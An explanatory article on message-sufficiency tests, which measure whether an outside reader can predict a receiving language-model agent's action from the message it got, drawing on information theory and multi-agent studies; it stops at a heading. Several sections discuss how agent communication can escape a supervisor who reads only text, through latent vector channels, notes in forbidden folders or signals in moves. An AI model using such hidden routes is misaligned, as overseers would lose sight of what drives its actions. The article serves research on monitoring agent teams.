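# Message-sufficiency tests: predicting what a receiving agent does from the message alone

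## The test and its parts

A message-sufficiency test measures how well an outsider can predict an agent's action from the message the agent received. One agent sends a message, a second agent acts on it, and an independent person or model who has seen only the message predicts the action. The agents are usually language models sharing a task, although the ideas behind the test come partly from research on people and on small trained networks.

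In a two-agent team that repairs software, for example, a planning agent has read the whole code repository, while an executing agent sees only one file. The planner sends the executor a message saying what to do next. A reader who has seen neither the repository nor the file then predicts the executor's next action from that message alone.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, built teams on this pattern and published some of the records. One record concerns a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, in which deleting a database entry could crash the program with a text-decoding error. Without a message, the executor edited base.py, a plausible file that does not contain the faulty code. When the planner sent a message, it had three fields: the action type "edit", the target file deletion.py, and a short rationale. The executor then edited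 deletion.py. A reader who saw only those three fields would probably have predicted this, but Xie and colleagues did not test whether readers could. They scored the executor against the benchmark's labels for the correct file and action type.

The planner in this case is the *sender* and the executor is the *receiver*. The *message* is what the sender passes to the receiver through the channel under test, here the text in the three fields. The receiver's *local view* is what it legitimately sees apart from the message, such as its instructions, the bug report and its one file. The *action* is what the receiver does next. The *reader* is a person or model that took no part in the exchange and predicts the action.

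The reader has to predict what the executor does, even when that action is wrong for the task. In another trace from Xie and colleagues, a user asked for the current temperature. Without a message, the executor chose the weather tool, which was the benchmark's recorded answer. When the planner sent a message telling it to read some stored messages instead, it did so. That step counts as an error on the benchmark, but a reader who predicted it would score a hit.

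### Running the test

The test has four steps.

1. Record the exchange. The experimenter runs the team as usual and stores each message exactly as the receiver got it, together with the receiver's local view at that moment and the action that followed.
2. Withhold everything but the message. The reader does not see the repository, the executor's file or instructions, any earlier messages, or the result.
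3. Collect predictions. The reader names the next action or, better, divides 100 per cent among the possible actions, before learning what happened.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded actions. This takes many exchanges, since a single hit may be luck.

The score depends on how finely the experimenter describes an action. Xie and colleagues recorded a target file and an action type, such as "read" or "edit". A reader of the Django message can predict nearly all of an action described this way, but could predict much less if the action were the exact lines of code that the executor writes. A claim that a message is sufficient therefore holds only for a stated description of the actions.

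The test's result also holds only for a particular receiver. Xie and colleagues stored one message about Astropy, an astronomy library, and gave it unchanged to two executors built on different language models. The message called for an edit to the file ndarithmetic.py. The executor built on Qwen-9B edited the file. The one built on GLM-5 chose to read it first, on the ground that it needed to examine the existing code. A reader who predicted an edit from the message would be right only about the Qwen-9B executor.

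### What the test is for

Teams of language models have traditionally exchanged text. The sender turns its internal computation into words, and the receiver turns those words into its own internal representation. *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls this process the "language bottleneck" and surveys an alternative, latent channels, through which one model passes internal numerical states to another without putting them into words.

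The bottleneck is a drawback for an engineer but can help a supervisor, because a person can read whatever goes through it. A designer may therefore require a team's reasoning to pass through readable messages. This helps the supervisor only if the messages carry what the receivers act on, which someone has to check. Human monitoring was already a motive for Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019). In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, they argued that people want to know why agents make their decisions and that understanding the agents' language would make this much easier.

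If removing a message changes what the receiver does, that shows only that the message matters. Suppose the planner writes "go ahead with the second option", and the list of options is in the executor's file. Without the message, the executor would wait or do something else. But a supervisor who reads only the message has almost no idea what the executor will do next.

### Measuring information in bits

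The simplest way to score a reader is to count its correct predictions, but that count doesn't show how sure the reader was or how much there was to learn from the message. Information theory has quantities for both, and a case with two outcomes is enough to explain them.

Suppose that over many recorded runs the executor edits either deletion.py or base.py, each in half of the runs. *Entropy* is the average uncertainty about the action:

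H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of runs in which action a occurs. If the executor is equally likely to edit either of two files, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If it edited deletion.py in nine runs out of ten and the other file in the tenth, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, because anyone who guessed deletion.py would usually be right.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which knowing the message reduces that uncertainty:

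I(M;A) = H(A) − H(A|M)

The last term, the *conditional entropy*, is the uncertainty about the action that remains after someone reads the message. If the planner names each of the two files equally often, and the executor edits the named file nine times out of ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the message carries 0.53 bits about the action. Researchers who train agents to communicate have used the mutual information between message and action under the name *instantaneous coordination*. Lowe and colleagues describe computing it from counts of how often each message from one agent occurs together with each action of the other.

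*Conditional mutual information* is the same reduction for someone who already knows something else, such as the receiver's local view, X:

I(M;A|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|M,X)

The conditional mutual information, I(M;A|X), can differ sharply from the unconditional I(M;A). In a variant of the example, each of the planner's messages places the bug either in "the file you have open" or in "the other file", equally often. The executor has deletion.py open in half of the runs and base.py in the rest, independently of the message, and it always edits the file the message indicates. A reader with the message alone cannot tell which file the executor will edit, so I(M;A) is zero. A reader who also knows which file is open (X) can predict every action, so I(M;A|X) is 1 bit.

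Lowe and colleagues describe such a case in a game whose payoffs change at random every round. One agent truthfully announces its move, and the other picks the best reply, which depends on the payoffs. The second agent clearly responds to the announcements, but instantaneous coordination is zero on average because it is computed from counts over all rounds that ignore the payoffs the second agent saw.

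Conditional mutual information also makes the idea of a sufficient message exact. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) use it to measure what a team loses when its agents send summaries instead of their evidence. The loss is the information the private evidence still adds about the outcome, given the reports and whatever the agents share. In their example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely in each case. If the agents exchange the types, they can tell whether the right type arrived. If they exchange only their honest estimates of the probability that the types match, each reports 50 per cent whatever it has seen, and the full one bit of uncertainty remains (log 2 nats in the paper).

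With the receiver's action in place of the outcome, the same formula defines sufficiency. A message is sufficient together with the local view when

I(A;W|M,X) = 0

where W is everything else in the situation. Someone who has the message and the local view could then learn nothing further from W that would improve the prediction. For a message to be sufficient alone, the local view has to count as part of W. The messages about "the other file" fail that stricter condition and meet the looser one.

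An experimenter has a set of predictions but does not know the true probabilities behind these formulas. *Log loss* connects the two. For each exchange, the reader's penalty is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the reader gave to the action that occurred. The penalty is 0.15 bits when q is 90 per cent, 1 bit at 50 per cent and 6.6 bits at 1 per cent.

In the earlier example, a planner names a file and the executor edits that file nine times out of ten. A reader who always gives the named file a probability of 90 per cent has an average log loss of 0.47 bits, which equals the conditional entropy. A reader who gives it 99 per cent makes the same guesses and is equally accurate, but has an average log loss of 0.68 bits because the occasional misses are penalised so heavily. Xie and colleagues include the proof that a predictor's expected log loss is never below the entropy. The excess is the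 Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones.

A low loss is therefore stronger evidence than a high one. The uncertainty a message leaves about the action cannot exceed the expected loss of a reader who has only the message, so a low average loss over enough exchanges shows that little uncertainty remains. A high average may mean that the message leaves the action open or that the reader predicts badly, and an experimenter cannot tell which from the average alone. From the overconfident reader's loss of 0.68 bits, an experimenter could conclude only that the message carries at least 0.32 bits about the action, when it carries 0.53.

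Two reference scores help to interpret the reader's score. The *blind baseline* is the same reader's score without the message, which in this example would be a loss of 1 bit at best. The *ceiling* is the best score any predictor could reach, given that the receiver may vary between runs on identical input. If the executor departs from the message purely at random, the ceiling is a loss of 0.47 bits. If it departs whenever its file contains a certain warning, a predictor that saw the file could achieve a lower loss. The *prediction gap* is the difference between the ceiling and the reader's score.

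### Where the parts come from

The information measures come largely from research on learned communication, in which neural networks develop their own code while they are trained to maximize a reward. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) survey that work in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* and warn that a receiver may ignore even a very informative message.

The outside reader has a precedent in psychology experiments that compare the person addressed in a conversation with an overhearer, who hears every word but cannot interact. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) reviews these experiments as background to its work on vision-language models.

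The prediction step comes from studies that measure whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict the model's outputs. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) use language models instead of people as the predictors. In such studies, the predictor reads the explanation, but no second agent receives it and acts on it.

Studies of language-model teams use real receivers and offer ways to intervene on the messages they receive. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced the sender's message for one problem with its message for another and measured how the receiver's answers changed. They also tested whether the message revealed if the sender's own answer was correct. They did not have a reader predict what the receiver would do.

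The test as a whole has no settled name. Researchers who study explanations call the prediction step "simulatability", and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) calls its version, with human users and model judges, a "forward simulation" experiment. The term "sufficiency" needs particular care because related work defines it by the correct answer or action rather than by what the recipient actually does. Chu and Shen use it for a message format that preserves enough information for the correct joint answer. They distinguish it from "selection", whether the sender picks out the relevant evidence, and "utilization", whether the recipient uses that evidence correctly. Xie and colleagues likewise define their "action-sufficient" target by the best next action. The Astropy message contained the right file and the right type of action, but a reader could not have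 predicted from it that GLM-5 would stop to read.

No published study appears to have run the complete test on language-model agents. The complete test includes an independent reader, the receiver's recorded actions, baseline scores, and a side route for information that the experimenters plant to see whether the test detects it.

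## Necessary, used and sufficient messages

The claim that a receiver depends on a message can mean that the receiver would have acted differently without the message, that it responded to the message's content, or that the content determines what it does. These claims need different experiments, and one can be true of a message when another is false.

### Definitions

A message is *necessary* if removing or replacing it changes the receiver's action. To find out, an experimenter holds the receiver's local view x fixed and compares

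p(a | x, m) with p(a | x, m′)

Here m is the original message and m′ is the experimenter's replacement, which may be empty. The comparison requires repeated runs because a receiver may act differently on identical input. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a design for games between language models, in which the experimenters insert one of two standard messages into an otherwise unchanged history.

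Removing a message and replacing it can give different results about whether the message is necessary. Suppose an executor waits for any message from the planner and then opens the file named in its bug report. Removing the message stops this executor, but replacing it with another message changes nothing. Now suppose the executor never waits, and follows the planner whenever the planner and the bug report disagree. If they agree, removing the message has no effect, but replacing it with one that names another file changes the action. Researchers who claim that a message is necessary should therefore state whether they removed it or replaced it.

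A receiver *uses* a message if replacing the message's content changes what the receiver does. An executor that waits for a starting signal needs a message but does not use its content. An executor that defers to the planner uses the content even when it could have done the task without it.

Sufficiency is about prediction, and it has a conditional form and a strict one. The formula already given, I(A;W|M,X) = 0, defines sufficiency conditional on the local view, with W standing for everything apart from the message and that view. For a message to be strictly sufficient, the local view must not improve the prediction either:

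I(A;X,W|M) = 0

The chain rule for mutual information connects the two:

I(A;X,W|M) = I(A;X|M) + I(A;W|M,X)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so a strictly sufficient message is also sufficient conditional on the local view. A message that is sufficient conditional on the local view is not strictly sufficient if the local view helps to predict the action. A bypass, which by definition reaches the receiver through neither M nor X, would add to I(A;W|M,X).

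Both conditions can hold even when the receiver acts at random. If the receiver tosses a fair coin whatever it reads, every message counts as sufficient because nothing else in the situation improves the prediction, even though nobody can predict the action better than half the time. The conditions also don't require that any actual reader be able to extract the information. A message in a code that the reader doesn't know may be strictly sufficient and still look like noise.

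### Four cases

An executor has to open one of four files. Over many runs it opens each equally often, so a reader without the message has 2 bits of uncertainty about which one it will open. The table shows how necessity combines with strict sufficiency.

| | Strictly sufficient | Not strictly sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Necessary** | The planner names one file. The executor has no other lead and opens it. Without the message it would ask for instructions. *Uncertainty left: 0 bits.* | The planner narrows the four files to two, and the executor's error log decides between them. Without the message it would ask for instructions. *Uncertainty left: 1 bit.* |
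| **Not necessary** | The executor's bug report already names the file, and the planner repeats the name. The executor follows the bug report whatever the planner writes. *Uncertainty left: 0 bits.* | The executor's bug report names the file, and the planner writes "good luck". The executor would have opened the same file anyway. *Uncertainty left: 2 bits.* |

A supervisor who reads the messages can predict every action of the executor that already knew the file name, but can't steer it by changing them. If the supervisor blocked a message, or edited it to name a safer file, the executor would carry on as before. A supervisor could therefore mistake messages that are only useful for monitoring this executor for messages that control it.

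The message that narrows four files to two changes what the executor does and removes one of the 2 bits, but a reader with only the message still has to guess between two files. In the table, the missing bit comes from the error log, which is part of the local view, so the message is sufficient once the reader also has the log. If the executor instead chose using a note that another agent had left in a shared folder outside its local view, the message would be insufficient with or without the local view. If the executor chose between the two files at random, the message would be sufficient in both cases, because no other information would improve the prediction.

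A well-calibrated reader who sees only the message has an average log loss of 1 bit in each of these versions. To tell the versions apart, the experimenter has to give the reader the log, or run the executor repeatedly on identical input and check whether it always chooses the same file.

### Signalling and listening

Experiments on small trained networks showed that a message can be informative without affecting the agent that receives it. Lowe and colleagues use *positive signalling* for cases where an agent's messages depend statistically on what the agent observes or does, and *positive listening* for cases where at least one message makes the receiving agent behave differently than it would if the message were replaced with zeros. They found agents that signalled to partners whose behaviour barely changed in response.

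The two agents played matrix games in which each chose among two, four or eight actions, and a payoff table gave its reward for every combination of choices. Both agents saw both tables. Before they acted, one agent sent a single symbol and the other replied with one. Sending a symbol did not reduce an agent's reward, and the symbols had no meaning at the start of training. The agents did not learn to communicate when the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, but when the payoffs changed at random every round, each agent's symbols began to predict its own next action.

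Lowe and colleagues measured this with *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own subsequent action. They then changed the training to find out what produced the relationship. Symbols drawn at random scored between 0.001 and 0.016 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Training condition | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
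| Each agent sees a random symbol instead of the one sent | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

When each agent received a random symbol instead of the one sent to it, the sent symbols could not influence anyone, yet they predicted the sender's action as well as before. Rewards hardly changed, averaging 1.42 with two actions, compared with 1.43 in normal training. The relationship between messages and actions almost disappeared when separate networks produced them. In the normal design, one network produces both. The network's last hidden layer learns to separate situations by the action the agent is about to take, and a message output attached to that layer picks up the same distinction even if the output's weights are random.

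Lowe and colleagues also asked why the partners ignored information about what the other agent was going to do. They trained another network, a *probe*, to predict an agent's action from the inputs its partner received. Removing the message did not significantly lower the probe's accuracy, because the payoff tables already revealed most of what the symbol revealed about the action. The probe resembles the outside reader in a message-sufficiency test, except that it predicted the sender's action rather than the receiver's.

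As a remedy, Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure that requires intervention, the *causal influence of communication*. The experimenter freezes one situation, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of its actions change. For a single situation x, the measure is

Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a|x,m) log [ p(a|x,m) / p(a|x) ]

where p(m) is the probability that the sender would send m in that situation, and p(a|x) is the average of p(a|x,m) over those messages. The experimenter then averages the result over many situations. This is the conditional mutual information I(M;A|X) with messages that the experimenter has set, and it avoids the fault that Lowe and colleagues found in instantaneous coordination, which ignores what the receiver sees.

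In the matrix games, Lowe and colleagues compared this measure with the value it takes when changing the message has no effect. The measure was within 2 per cent of that value in 89 per cent of games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of games with eight. Scrambling the messages still left speaker consistency intact when they used a different training method and gave the agents a memory of the previous five rounds.

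If a planner always sends the same message in a given situation, that message has a probability of 1, and the formula gives a causal influence of zero however strongly the executor would react to a different message. To test whether the executor responds to messages, an experimenter has to give other messages a nonzero probability.

A drop in performance when the channel is switched off is weak evidence that the agents were communicating. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so replacing the messages with zeros may disrupt a receiver that never got anything useful from the messages. Lazaridou and Baroni add that the extra capacity of a channel may have helped the agents to learn without carrying any communication. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training a separate set of agents without the channel to test whether communication raises the reward.

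### Replacing and removing what language models send

Removing a message also changes the kind of prompt a language model receives, so the same caution applies. Zhang and Emu adapted signalling, listening and causal influence to language models that pass each other internal states. They compared the receiver's accuracy with the proper message, with no message, and with a message the sender had produced for a different problem. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the message appeared to have almost no effect on the accuracy of a team built on the small model Qwen3-4B, which was 1 percentage point lower with the message than without it.

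Receiving a message from the wrong problem lowered the team's score by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the correct message raised the score by 5.17. Only removing messages would have suggested that they hardly mattered, although the receiver was responding to both their presence and their content. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the two effects had the opposite signs, but Zhang and Emu ran that comparison on only 60 problems.

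*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) provides a clearer case of a receiver using a message's content. The agents were diffusion language models, which write by refining many positions of a text together, and they passed each other numerical vectors. On a synthetic task with the model Tiny-A2D, the receiver answered 8.6 per cent of questions correctly without a message, 72.9 per cent with the right message and 9.3 per cent with a message from an example with a different answer. When the experimenters replaced the sender's fact, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4 per cent of examples and gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9 per cent.

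Those last two figures show how necessity differs from prediction. In at least 16.5 per cent of examples, the replacement changed the receiver's answer, but not to the one the new fact implied. An outsider who knew the fact and predicted the answer it implied would have been wrong in all of these, even though the message clearly affected the receiver. With the larger model Dream-7B, on a different task, the receiver always switched to the replacement answer, so the same outsider would have made no mistakes. The experiment had no such outsider, and a person could not have read the vectors directly.

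When messages are text, researchers can also test which kinds of content matter. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, studied five ways of organizing a team of three language-model agents, on maths, general questions and code. They sorted the content of the agents' messages into five kinds: answers, reasoning, verification, references to another agent's work, and statements that an answer was unchanged. GPT-4o labelled the sentences and agreed with human annotators on 92 per cent of a held-out sample. They then reran the discussions with one kind of content masked throughout. As a control, they masked random stretches of text of the same average length. In the teams built on a code-tuned model, the control never changed accuracy by more than 1.2 points.

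Chun and Ahmed conclude that the absence of reasoning and verification significantly degrades performance, but their detailed results are mixed. When the reasoning was masked on maths with the general-purpose model, the reported change was −18.63 per cent in a chain of a planner, a solver and a reviewer, +18.12 per cent in a chain of three agents with identical instructions, and −1.07 per cent on average over the five kinds of team. Masking verification raised average accuracy on general questions for both models. Masking the answers often helped too, perhaps because later agents had been copying earlier mistakes.

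The sizes of these changes should be treated with caution, because one entry adds 70.42 to a baseline accuracy of 34.88 per cent, which would come to more than 100 per cent if both figures covered the same problems. Chun and Ahmed's counts of individual problems are easier to interpret. Masking the reasoning turned a success into a failure on 5.7 per cent of problems, the highest rate for any kind of content, and masking references did so on 4.8 per cent.

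Even these counts can miss content that a receiver acted on. If masking some content made five problems in a hundred fail and five others succeed, accuracy would stay the same although at least ten answers had changed. A receiver might also move from one wrong answer to another, which would not change accuracy either. Chun and Ahmed masked each kind of content in every agent's messages over several rounds, so their results describe whole discussions. To show that one message was necessary, an experimenter would have to mask only that message and record what the receiving agent did next.

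### The action taken and the right action

Whether a message predicts the receiver's action is a separate question from whether it contains the right answer, which is what Chu and Shen study. They write Y for the correct outcome, U for all the agents' private evidence and S for what the agents share. If the agents send only their honest probability estimates, P, the team's *reporting loss* is the difference between the lowest expected log loss possible with the estimates and the lowest possible with the evidence itself:

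H(Y|S,P) − H(Y|S,U) = I(Y;U|S,P)

The two sides are equal because the estimates follow from the evidence, so someone who has U learns nothing more from P. In the earlier example of the two connector types, every estimate is 50 per cent, so the reporting loss is the full 1 bit.

Probability estimates don't always lose information. In another task, three agents each have a sensor reading that is right 70 per cent of the time and must judge whether a machine is faulty. All three also see the result of a shared inspection. The estimates are enough if the sensors' errors are independent given the machine's true state. The team adds the agents' log-odds and subtracts the extra copies of the shared evidence, which every estimate includes. If the inspection is uninformative and all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying these gives odds of 343 to 27, or a probability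 of about 93 per cent. When Chu and Shen combined the reports of their two Qwen models by this rule, they recovered the exact joint probability in all 32 patterns of readings.

Chu and Shen then tried a fuller version of the connector problem, in which a product had to match an order in connector type, capacity and temperature rating. The same rule for combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, whichever of three models supplied the estimates. When the deciding model received the specifications themselves, it was right in all 60 cases. Both Qwen models had reported their local probabilities exactly, so their errors came from the message format. In a separate task with nine settings, the measured penalty for the larger Qwen model stayed within 0.020 nats of the calculated reporting loss. The smaller model's penalty differed more from the calculated loss because the model made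 mistakes both in its estimates and in reading complete evidence.

A sender may leave out the right information even when the message format could carry it. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has an error code, and another has a manual that gives a yes-or-no service decision for each code. If the agent with the manual has to write first, it doesn't know which entry matters. Sending a manual with 64 entries takes about 64 bits, whereas asking about one code takes 6 bits and answering takes 1. With a limit of 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100, and sending as many labelled entries as would fit gave 74. Asking first had no advantage when Chu and Shen packed the manual into a hexadecimal code. The complete manual then fitted within the limit, and both methods were right in all 50 cases sampled.

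Some of the errors happened because an agent left out necessary information. The smaller Qwen model's teams made 18 errors in the exchanges where agents wrote in turn, and in all of them the error code had never reached the deciding agent. From such a message, an outsider could have given the correct decision a probability of only 50 per cent, but the deciding agent gave a probability of 0 or 1 in 17 of the 18 cases.

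The opposite failure appeared with a manual of 1,024 entries. The whole manual fitted into 256 tokens in the compact code, and the deciding agent received all of it along with the error code. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the larger Qwen model still answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. When Chu and Shen reran the test with identical prompts and raised the limit to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly. The first run's messages had therefore contained the correct answers, but the model had needed more reasoning tokens to find them.

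The deciding agent, which Chu and Shen call a "reader", is the receiver of the message, and no outsider predicted its answers. An outsider who decoded the table perfectly and always predicted the correct entry would have been wrong about the receiver in three of 25 cases under the shorter allowance. These wrong predictions would not prove that anything besides the message and the prompt had influenced the receiver. Chu and Shen ran the model at temperature zero, which largely removes chance from its output, so the prompt and the message may have determined even the wrong answers. To predict those, the outsider would have had to know how this model goes wrong when it has too little room to reason.

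## What the reader sees besides the message

Even when an experimenter asks for a prediction "from the message alone", the reader has to be told at least what counts as an answer. Suppose a planner writes "Edit the other file" to an executor that can read or edit either of two files, deletion.py and base.py. With only this message, the reader can predict an edit but can't name the file. Given a list of the four possible actions, the reader can rule out the two that involve reading, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty if both files are equally likely. If the reader also knows that the bug is a crash when the program deletes a database entry, deletion.py is the better guess. If that guess is right in 80 per cent of such cases, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain. A reader who can also see that the executor has base.py open can tell that "the other file" is deletion.py, which removes the remaining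 uncertainty.

Each of these readers is taking a different test.

| The reader has | Question the score answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The message only | Could someone who intercepted the message, and knew nothing else, work out the action? | Messages that refer to something the receiver can see will fail |
| The message and a list of possible actions | Does the message single out one of the receiver's options? | The list may give away part of the answer |
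| The message and a description of the task | Could a supervisor who knows what the team is doing, but not what this receiver sees, foresee the action? | The reader may solve the task and ignore the message |
| The message and the receiver's full local view | Do the message and the permitted inputs account for the action? | The local view may predict the action without the message |

Asking a reader to divide 100 per cent among the possible actions tells them what those actions are. A reader who has only the message must answer in free text, and someone then has to judge whether an answer such as "change the deletion code" matches what the executor did. Free-text answers can't be scored with log loss in its usual form.

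Giving the reader a list of possible actions is harmless if the receiver chose from the same list. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had language models play the board game Diplomacy with every legal move listed in the prompt, so a reader with that list would know nothing the players didn't. An executor that writes its own commands has no such list, so giving one to the reader can add information. If the planner mentions "the test file" and only one listed file is a test, the reader learns a file name that the message did not contain.

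### A working channel that fails the strict test

In the smallest example of the difficulty, the message M and the local view X are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. The receiver's action is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

| M | X | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row occurs in a quarter of the runs. Whichever message the reader sees, the action is 0 in one of the two matching rows and 1 in the other, so

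H(A) = 1 bit, H(A|M) = 1 bit, and I(M;A) = 0

A reader who also has the local view can look up the row:

H(A|M,X) = 0, and I(M;A|X) = 1 bit

The earlier messages about "the file you have open" and "the other file" work this way. The receiver acts on every message, and flipping any one of them flips the action. But with the message alone, the reader predicts the action no better than chance, so an experimenter who ran only this strict test would wrongly conclude that a perfectly working channel carried nothing.

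The local view by itself is just as useless to the reader, since I(X;A) is also zero. The chain rule allows two ways of splitting the single bit:

I(M,X;A) = I(M;A) + I(X;A|M) = 0 + 1

I(M,X;A) = I(X;A) + I(M;A|X) = 0 + 1

The experimenter will credit the whole bit to whichever the reader sees second, the message or the local view. The improvement from one condition to the next therefore depends on the order in which the experimenter adds them, and it does not measure how important each was to the receiver.

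The message-only score also depends on how much the local views vary. If X is 0 in nine runs out of ten, a reader who always predicts that the action equals the message will be right nine times out of ten, and I(M;A) rises from 0 to 0.53 bits, even though the receiver still follows the same rule. A team could therefore do well on a message-only test with similar tasks and fail it with more varied ones, without any change in how its agents communicate.

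### Instantaneous coordination

Instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between one agent's message and another's action, has this fault because it leaves out what the second agent saw. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) introduced the measure in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They averaged it over all the steps of a game and took the highest value for any pair of agents.

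Jaques and colleagues had agents gather apples in two simulated worlds and gave some of them an extra reward when their symbols influenced what the others did. Agents without that reward showed almost no coordination. Agents with it showed high coordination, but only when the analysis was limited to steps where influence was at least average. An agent's influence rose above its own average in less than 10 per cent of steps.

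To find those steps, they needed to know the listener's situation. Their measure of influence resembles the one Lowe and colleagues proposed, but it holds the listener's view of the world fixed, and the fuller version also fixes the listener's internal memory. The same paper contains both a measure that ignores the local view and one that accounts for it. Selecting the influential steps would not have helped in the exclusive-or example, because every message there is influential and instantaneous coordination is still zero.

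Lowe and colleagues made the objection with their game of changing payoffs, in which one agent truthfully announces its move and the other picks the best reply. Suppose each agent has two moves and the first chooses by tossing a coin. Because the payoffs are random, both announcements have the same best reply in half of the rounds. A reader who sees only the payoffs can be certain of the reply in those rounds and has to guess in the rest, and so is right 75 per cent of the time. A reader who sees only the announcement is right half the time, and one who sees both is always right. Given the payoffs, the announcement provides 0.5 bits of information about the reply on average, but instantaneous coordination is zero.

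Lowe and colleagues accept high instantaneous coordination as sufficient evidence that an agent is listening. This seems too lenient when both agents see the same things. If the planner and the executor read the same bug report, an executor that ignores the planner may still open the files the planner names. Its actions will then be strongly associated with the planner's messages.

### When the context does the message's work

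Giving the reader the local view solves the exclusive-or problem but makes a good prediction harder to interpret. If the view alone removes 0.9 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about an action, the message can add at most 0.1 bits, so a reader with both may predict almost perfectly, nearly all because of the view. A reader with everything the receiver had is nearly a copy of the receiver and might predict well even if the planner had sent nothing. Its score should be compared with that of the same reader given the same view but no message.

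A more serious risk is that the experimenter hands over a bypass as "context". In a variant of the exclusive-or example, the executor has no informative local view. Its action depends on the message and on a note, B, that a third agent has left in a folder the executor is not supposed to read:

A = M ⊕ B

Here ⊕ stands for exclusive-or. If the reader doesn't see the note, no prediction can be right more than half the time. The executor always does the same thing on identical input, so the prediction gap is a full bit, and the experimenter has reason to look for another source of information. But if the experimenter copies the executor's entire input, including the note, and labels it the local view, the reader predicts every action, and the message and the local view together pass the test as sufficient.

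The numbers are the same as in the harmless case with X. No calculation on the recorded data can distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in whether the executor was allowed to see the second bit. An experimenter therefore has to decide what belongs in the local view before looking at any results, and should list each permitted input, its source and the latest time it may arrive. Anything else in the executor's input counts as outside information, even though the executor saw it.

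For some items, the experimenter has to decide whether the reader should see them. In the game harness of Duffy and colleagues, a player's prompt contains the state of the board, a private diary, and a label for each rival, ranging from "enemy" to "ally". The harness updates the labels after each round of negotiation, so they partly reflect earlier conversations. An experimenter testing one message could reasonably treat the labels as part of the local view. One testing whether the whole conversation explains a move should leave them out, since they would show the reader part of the conversation's effect. Both choices are defensible but produce different scores, so an experimenter who chose after seeing the results could pick the more flattering one.

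The experimenter should also report all four conditions in order, using the same reader and the same exchanges and adding one kind of information at a time. A poor score with the message alone and a score near the ceiling with the local view would mean that the message depends on its context. If the score is still poor in the condition with the most information, the reader may be weak or there may be a bypass. An ideal predictor would never do worse with more information, so a score that falls from one condition to the next points to a problem with the reader. Extra information can confuse real predictors. Duffy and colleagues found that their players issued more successful orders when the prompt left out the orders from earlier turns.

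Which score matters most depends on its use. A supervisor who will see only messages and a task description should not rely on a score from readers who also had the executor's files. The local-view condition is more useful to an investigator looking for a bypass, because poor predictions in the other conditions may only mean that the reader lacked those files.

### Diplomacy as a natural test case

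The board game Diplomacy shows how hard it can be to separate a message from its context in a setting that wasn't designed for it. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Before each main turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. Attacks often need another player's support, but no agreement is binding. A player's next move depends on both the board, which everyone can see, and these private conversations.

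In the game Diplomacy, the meaning of a message often depends on the board. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had annotators formally record the moves that players' messages referred to. In one message, England tells Germany that Germany can take St Petersburg if it is in Sweden by the next turn, and adds "I will support you there". The annotators needed to know who wrote the message, the season and the state of the board to work out that England's fleet in Norway would support a German fleet in the Skagerrak.

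Of the 8,878 annotated utterances, 4,412 contained no intended move. Only 598 of the other 4,466, or 13 per cent, specified the move completely. The rest left out details such as a unit's type, location or nationality, or agreed to a proposal without naming it. A reader with only one of these messages would often be unable to identify the suggested move, let alone predict whether the recipient would make it.

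Wongkamjan and colleagues then trained a program to do the annotation and measured its agreement with the human annotations on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding information about who sent and received each message raised the score from 61.9 to 64.6. Further changes, including replacing pronouns with country names, raised it to 66.6. The scores compare a short series of cumulative conditions, but they measure how well the program interprets messages, not how well it predicts what recipients do.

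Showing the reader the board fills in the missing details, but it also reveals a second channel. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) describes how players who cannot exchange messages signal through their orders. They can propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit, or a draw by convoying units to Switzerland. One of the agents that Jaques and colleagues trained also signaled without a message channel. It moved only when it was pursuing an apple, so another agent could infer from its movement that there was an apple outside its own field of view. A reader who has the board and the history of orders may therefore pick up signals that a supervisor monitoring only the text would miss. An experimenter can include these signals in the permitted local view, but then cannot claim that the text carried them.

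#### How far talk explained Cicero's success

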